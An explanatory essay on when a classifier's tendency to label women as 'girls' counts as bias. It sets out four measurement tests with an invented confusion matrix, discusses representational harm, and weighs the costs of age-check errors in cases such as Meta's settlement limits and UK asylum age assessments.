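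## When a lopsided error pattern counts as a bias

Someone who calls a classifier biased because it labels women as girls could mean at least four things, and a classifier can be biased in one sense but not another.

### Four meanings and four tests

Each meaning has its own test, and a result above zero indicates a bias in that sense:

| What "bias" means | Name of the test | Formula |
|---|---|---|
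| The classifier labels more women as girls than girls as women | Directional asymmetry | woman-to-girl rate − girl-to-woman rate |
| It labels more women as girls than men as boys | Gender gap in child labels | woman-to-girl rate − man-to-boy rate |
| It labels more women as girls than people do | Excess over people | classifier's woman-to-girl rate − people's rate for the same pictures |
| The dataset gives a false picture of women | Dataset skew | share of women in the dataset with some feature − share in a reference population |

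The feature in the last test could be looking younger than 25 or wearing a bikini. The reference population is the group of women the pictures should represent.

Here is an invented confusion matrix, in percent:

| Ground-truth label | Answer: man | Answer: woman | Answer: boy | Answer: girl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 88 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| woman | 4 | 83 | 1 | 12 |
| boy | 7 | 1 | 80 | 12 |
| girl | 1 | 18 | 11 | 70 |

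Suppose also that people label 4% of the same women as girls, and that 15% of women in both the dataset and the reference population look younger than 25. The directional asymmetry is 12 − 18 = −6 points, the gender gap is 12 − 7 = +5, the excess over people is 12 − 4 = +8, and the dataset skew is 15 − 15 = 0. The gender gap and the excess over people indicate a bias, the directional asymmetry points in the opposite direction, and the dataset skew indicates no bias.

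The confusion matrix is enough to measure the directional asymmetry and the gender gap, but measuring the excess over people also requires people's answers. An inaccurate classifier makes more errors of every kind, so an excess in one direction may not indicate bias, and it helps to check the other direction too. If people label 14% of girls as women, a classifier that differed from people only in being three times as error-prone would label 12% of women as girls and 42% of girls as women. This classifier labels only 18% of girls as women, so its errors are split differently between the two directions as well as being more frequent.

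Whether a dataset is skewed depends on what it is compared with. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that researchers typically compare a dataset with a uniform distribution, in which every group is equally large. For age, that would require as many women of 90 as women of 30. Using a census as the reference would give a different result, and so would using a survey of the people whose photographs the classifier will process. Fröhlich and colleagues use "bias" in this sense when they write about leaf colour, and they suggest including a balanced number of trees from every season.

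### Is the pattern only ambiguity?

One can object that none of this is bias. If no correct label exists for a woman who looks 19, a classifier's error rate measures only how well it agrees with the labellers' convention. Fröhlich and colleagues seem to lean towards this view. They discuss leaf colour and the anglers in the flatfish pictures under headings that contain the word "bias", but the five people classes under "Ambiguous Human Class Labels". Birhane objects more broadly that systems that sort people reduce messy and ambiguous phenomena to a single representation.

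A little arithmetic shows how much the labels matter. Take a set of pictures labelled either "woman" or "girl", and a classifier that always gives one of these two answers. Then:

woman-to-girl errors − girl-to-woman errors = number of "girl" answers − number of "girl" labels

When the classes are equally large, directional asymmetry shows only whether the classifier predicts "girl" more often than "girl" appears as a label in the dataset. Girls who are classified correctly count once in each total, so they cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. Relabelling ten borderline pictures from "girl" to "woman" would raise the difference by ten, although the classifier would not have changed.

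But the same arithmetic supports a reply. When people and a network label the same pictures, one can subtract the people's difference from the network's, and the number of "girl" labels drops out:

| | "Girl" answers | Difference with 100 "girl" labels | Difference with 90 "girl" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 100 | 0 | +10 |
| People | 90 | −10 | 0 |
| Network minus people | 10 | 10 | 10 |

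Relabelling changes both scores but not the difference between them. If the only problem were unclear pictures, and the network labelled them the same way people do, this difference would be about zero, so a consistent difference needs another explanation.

The blog Educated Guesswork makes a related distinction between random errors and deterministic errors, which tend to recur when someone repeats a test. Unlike an unsure person, a trained network normally gives the same answer for the same photograph every time, so a woman it labels "girl" is unlikely to correct the error by resubmitting the photograph.

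The reply shows that there is something to explain, but not that the network misjudges women. If "girl" covers a wider range of ages in the CIFAR-100 labels than it does for the study's participants, the gap reflects two different conventions for using the word.

But labelling conventions can be unequal. Schumann and colleagues, for example, describe "girl" being used more loosely than "boy". Suppose labellers switch from "girl" to "woman" at an apparent age of 22 but from "boy" to "man" at 18, and a network learns to reproduce their labels perfectly. It will call women who look 20 girls and men who look 20 men, but its confusion matrix will contain no errors, so its directional asymmetry and gender gap will both be zero.

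Error rates can't reveal this kind of inequality, because they are measured against the convention. Birhane's thesis has a section titled "Bias is not a Deviation from the 'Correct' Description", and in this case the bias is in the description itself. To detect it, researchers would need estimates of apparent age from people who had not seen the labels. For each sex, they could then find the age at which half of the answers use the adult's word instead of the child's, and subtract one age from the other. In the example, the difference is 22 − 18 = 4 years.

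Ambiguity is a good explanation for many errors on women of about 20, but a poor one for the congresswomen whom image taggers labelled "girl", because they were all 34 or older.

### When the label itself does harm

Calling a grown woman a girl may be harmful even if it has no further consequences. Katzman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources, such as a job or a loan. A representational harm affects how people see a group, and so its standing in society. Image tags are prone to cause representational harm because people read them, for example in photo searches or in descriptions for blind users.

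Katzman and colleagues describe four types of representational harm. A system demeans a group if its output suggests that members of the group deserve less respect than others. It stereotypes a group if its output reflects an over-general belief about the group, as when it tags female doctors as nurses. It erases a group if it fails to recognise the group's members or what matters to them, and it reifies a group if it treats a contested social boundary as natural and fixed.

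Calling an adult woman a "girl" fits the first type best. Katzman and colleagues point out that a tag can be harmless in itself but demeaning when a system applies it to a particular group, such as "costume" for a religious group's wedding clothes. "Girl" correctly describes an eight-year-old but suggests immaturity when applied to a senator. A related study of image captions by Wang and colleagues counted "girls" for women as demeaning for a similar reason.

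How to measure this harm depends on what one thinks is wrong with the label. If calling a woman a "girl" is objectionable in itself, researchers can count how often it happens, which Katzman and colleagues call an incidence-based approach. If the problem is that women receive less respect than men, the gender gap is the better measure. A classifier that labels 16% of women as girls and 16% of men as boys has no gender gap, but it still often calls women girls. Katzman and colleagues conclude that no single measurement is definitive and recommend that researchers state which harm they are measuring.

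Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether people who see such tags think less of women. The effect probably depends on the woman's age. Many English speakers would find "girl" unremarkable for a student of 19 and patronising for a surgeon of 45. Some readers will think a count that treats both alike overstates the harm, so it would be useful to report the count by apparent age.

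A more radical objection is that software shouldn't classify gender from appearance at all. Labeling people "man" or "woman" this way assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two genders. The software also assigns the label without asking the person, which Katzman and colleagues treat as a harm to the individual, separate from any harm to the group. On this view, higher accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Katzman and colleagues list a system that appears to apply gender tags perfectly as an example of reifying, because perfect accuracy isn't possible.

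This objection applies to "woman" as much as to "girl", so it would apply even to a classifier that never confused the two. But researchers who reject gender labels altogether can't measure a gender gap. Schumann and colleagues oppose using their labels to build gender or age classifiers, yet they consider such labels necessary for checking whether a system works equally well for everyone.

### What the two errors cost

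When software controls access to a service, mistaking adults for minors has practical consequences. In August 2026, a US federal judge entered a consent judgment that sets accuracy limits for Meta's age checks, as ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports. The judgment settles claims by most US states that Facebook and Instagram harmed children. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, quotes the limits. These are the largest shares of minors whom the checks may classify as adults:

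| Real age | Commercial methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16–17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |

EFF points out that there is no limit for the opposite error, classifying adults as minors. Adults whom Meta misclassifies this way can appeal, but they have a teenager's account until they succeed. They can't use the services between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging, and are limited to two hours a day, not counting long videos. They also see less content. Teenagers can have these restrictions loosened by linking their account to a parent's, but that isn't a reasonable solution for a 25-year-old woman.

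Even a low error rate can affect many adults when most of a service's users are adults. Suppose a service has 900,000 adults and 100,000 teenagers. If it misclassifies 10% of the teenagers and 2% of the adults, 10,000 teenagers get adult accounts and 18,000 adults get teenagers' accounts. A company that only has to limit how often teenagers get adult accounts can do so by treating everyone whose age is in doubt as a minor.

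The limits also apply to boys and girls combined. If the two groups were equally large, a method that classified 6% of boys and 14% of girls aged 16 and 17 as adults would just meet the 10% limit.

Meta also looks for signs of age in the pictures people post. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), the company deactivates an account it believes belongs to a child under 13 and deletes it unless the owner proves their age. In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, Ortutay (2026) quotes a Meta blog post that lists "height or bone structure" among the visual cues. In July 2026, Meta corrected its announcement to say that the software uses no biometric data and recognises only "general visual patterns". If the software did treat small stature as a sign of youth, it would probably flag more women than men, since women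 are shorter on average. Meta's announcement gives no error rates for either sex.

Meta says a separate system for older teenagers has moved millions of Instagram accounts in four countries to teenagers' settings, but it doesn't say how many of these accounts belonged to adults. Ruchica S (2026) reports in *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* that Meta is extending the checks worldwide and that they can override an adult's stated birthday.

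Software that screens images for minors can also flag lawful pictures of adults. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (2025) evaluates such software with the F2 score, which gives missed minors more weight than false alarms:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of flagged people who really are minors, and R is the share of minors whom the software flags. The study's best model raised F2 from 0.801 to 0.857 at a "false-adult rate" of 1%, which presumably means that 1% of minors passed as adults, so R is 0.99. The formula then gives a P of about 45% before the improvement and 56% after it, so about 44 of every 100 people flagged by the better model were adults. That number would be higher on a website where minors are rarer than in the test set.

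The opposite error, mistaking a minor for an adult, can leave a child without protection. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites official figures on asylum seekers' ages. Of 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026, officials initially assessed 43%, or about 2,750 people, as adults. Among those initially assessed as adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. If that share held for the whole year, roughly 470 children would have been affected. These mistakes occur without facial age estimation, so they are also the standard for judging the software.

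Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* cites a charity's finding that children as young as 14 had to share rooms with unrelated adults. Lighthouse Reports' 2026 investigation *Asylum by Algorithm* reports that a child whom officials take for an adult may also face detention and forced removal.

The UK Home Office plans to have immigration officers use Cognitec's age-estimation software from 2027 as an aid to their own judgement. Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office evaluation of software from seven companies. The best-performing system tended to overestimate teenagers' ages and was less accurate for female faces. For girls from Sub-Saharan Africa, its average error was 4.6 years. An overestimate of that size would make a 14-year-old girl appear to be over 18.

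Errors can vary by region of origin as well as gender, and a comparison of all girls with all boys would hide those differences. Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for Cognitec's software and found that the software judged more than half of 16-year-old West Africans to be over 18, compared with less than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans. For another NIST comparison, PPC Land reports that one algorithm's error rate for 17-year-old men, with a threshold of 25, ranged from 6% for Eastern Europeans to 84% for West Africans.

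There is much less evidence about how the practical harms differ by gender. The asylum figures that POST cites combine boys and girls, and Meta's account figures combine women and men. The Home Office evaluation suggests that girls are at greater risk from errors in asylum checks, but it doesn't show how many girls would be placed in adult accommodation.

### Choosing a balance, or dropping the classes

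The better balance of errors depends on these costs. Let A be the cost of treating an adult as a minor, M the cost of treating a minor as an adult, and p the probability that the person in a picture is a minor. Treating the person as a minor has the lower expected cost if

p · M > (1 − p) · A, or p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a classifier correctly gives a woman a 15% chance of being under 18. With invented costs, the best decision about her differs from one use to another:

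| Use | A | M | Treat as a minor if p is above | Decision at p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a gambling site | 1 | 9 | 10% | minor, so ask for proof of age |
| Search in a private photo album | 1 | 1 | 50% | adult |
| Captions for pictures of a business conference | 4 | 1 | 80% | adult |

The gambling site will rightly treat many more adults as minors than minors as adults. A large asymmetry like this isn't a sign of bias if the developer chose it for a good reason, just as a shop's age buffer isn't a bias against adults. The gender gap is harder to justify this way, because protecting children is no reason to ask a 22-year-old woman for proof of age more often than a 22-year-old man who looks equally old.

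The formula fits asylum decisions less neatly because both errors are serious. POST notes that an adult placed among children could endanger them. Since both errors remain serious at any threshold, gathering more evidence about a doubtful case helps more than adjusting the threshold. POST quotes the head of the British Association of Social Workers, who considers assessment by social workers the best method because AI age estimation is fallible.

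Many systems don't need to know anyone's age or gender. Schumann and colleagues mention software that helps drivers avoid pedestrians, where failing to detect a person can be fatal and the difference between "woman" and "girl" is irrelevant. A single "person" class is clearly better for this purpose, but developers should merge the classes before annotators draw their boxes. If they only rename the output of a detector trained on four classes, it can still miss a woman because it fails to recognise her as a "woman".

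Removing labels can deprive users of information they want. Katzman and colleagues contrast a social media platform, which might remove certain tags to avoid demeaning anyone, with a service that describes pictures to blind people. The service's developers might decide that leaving out who is in a picture is worse than an occasional wrong tag. They could still use "person" when the classifier is unsure, or a description that people have chosen for themselves.

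An age check needs an age group but not a gender, so the labels "adult" and "minor" are enough. Developers who drop gender from the output should still label it in a separate set of test pictures, ideally as stated by the people shown, so that they can check whether the system mistakes more women than men for minors.
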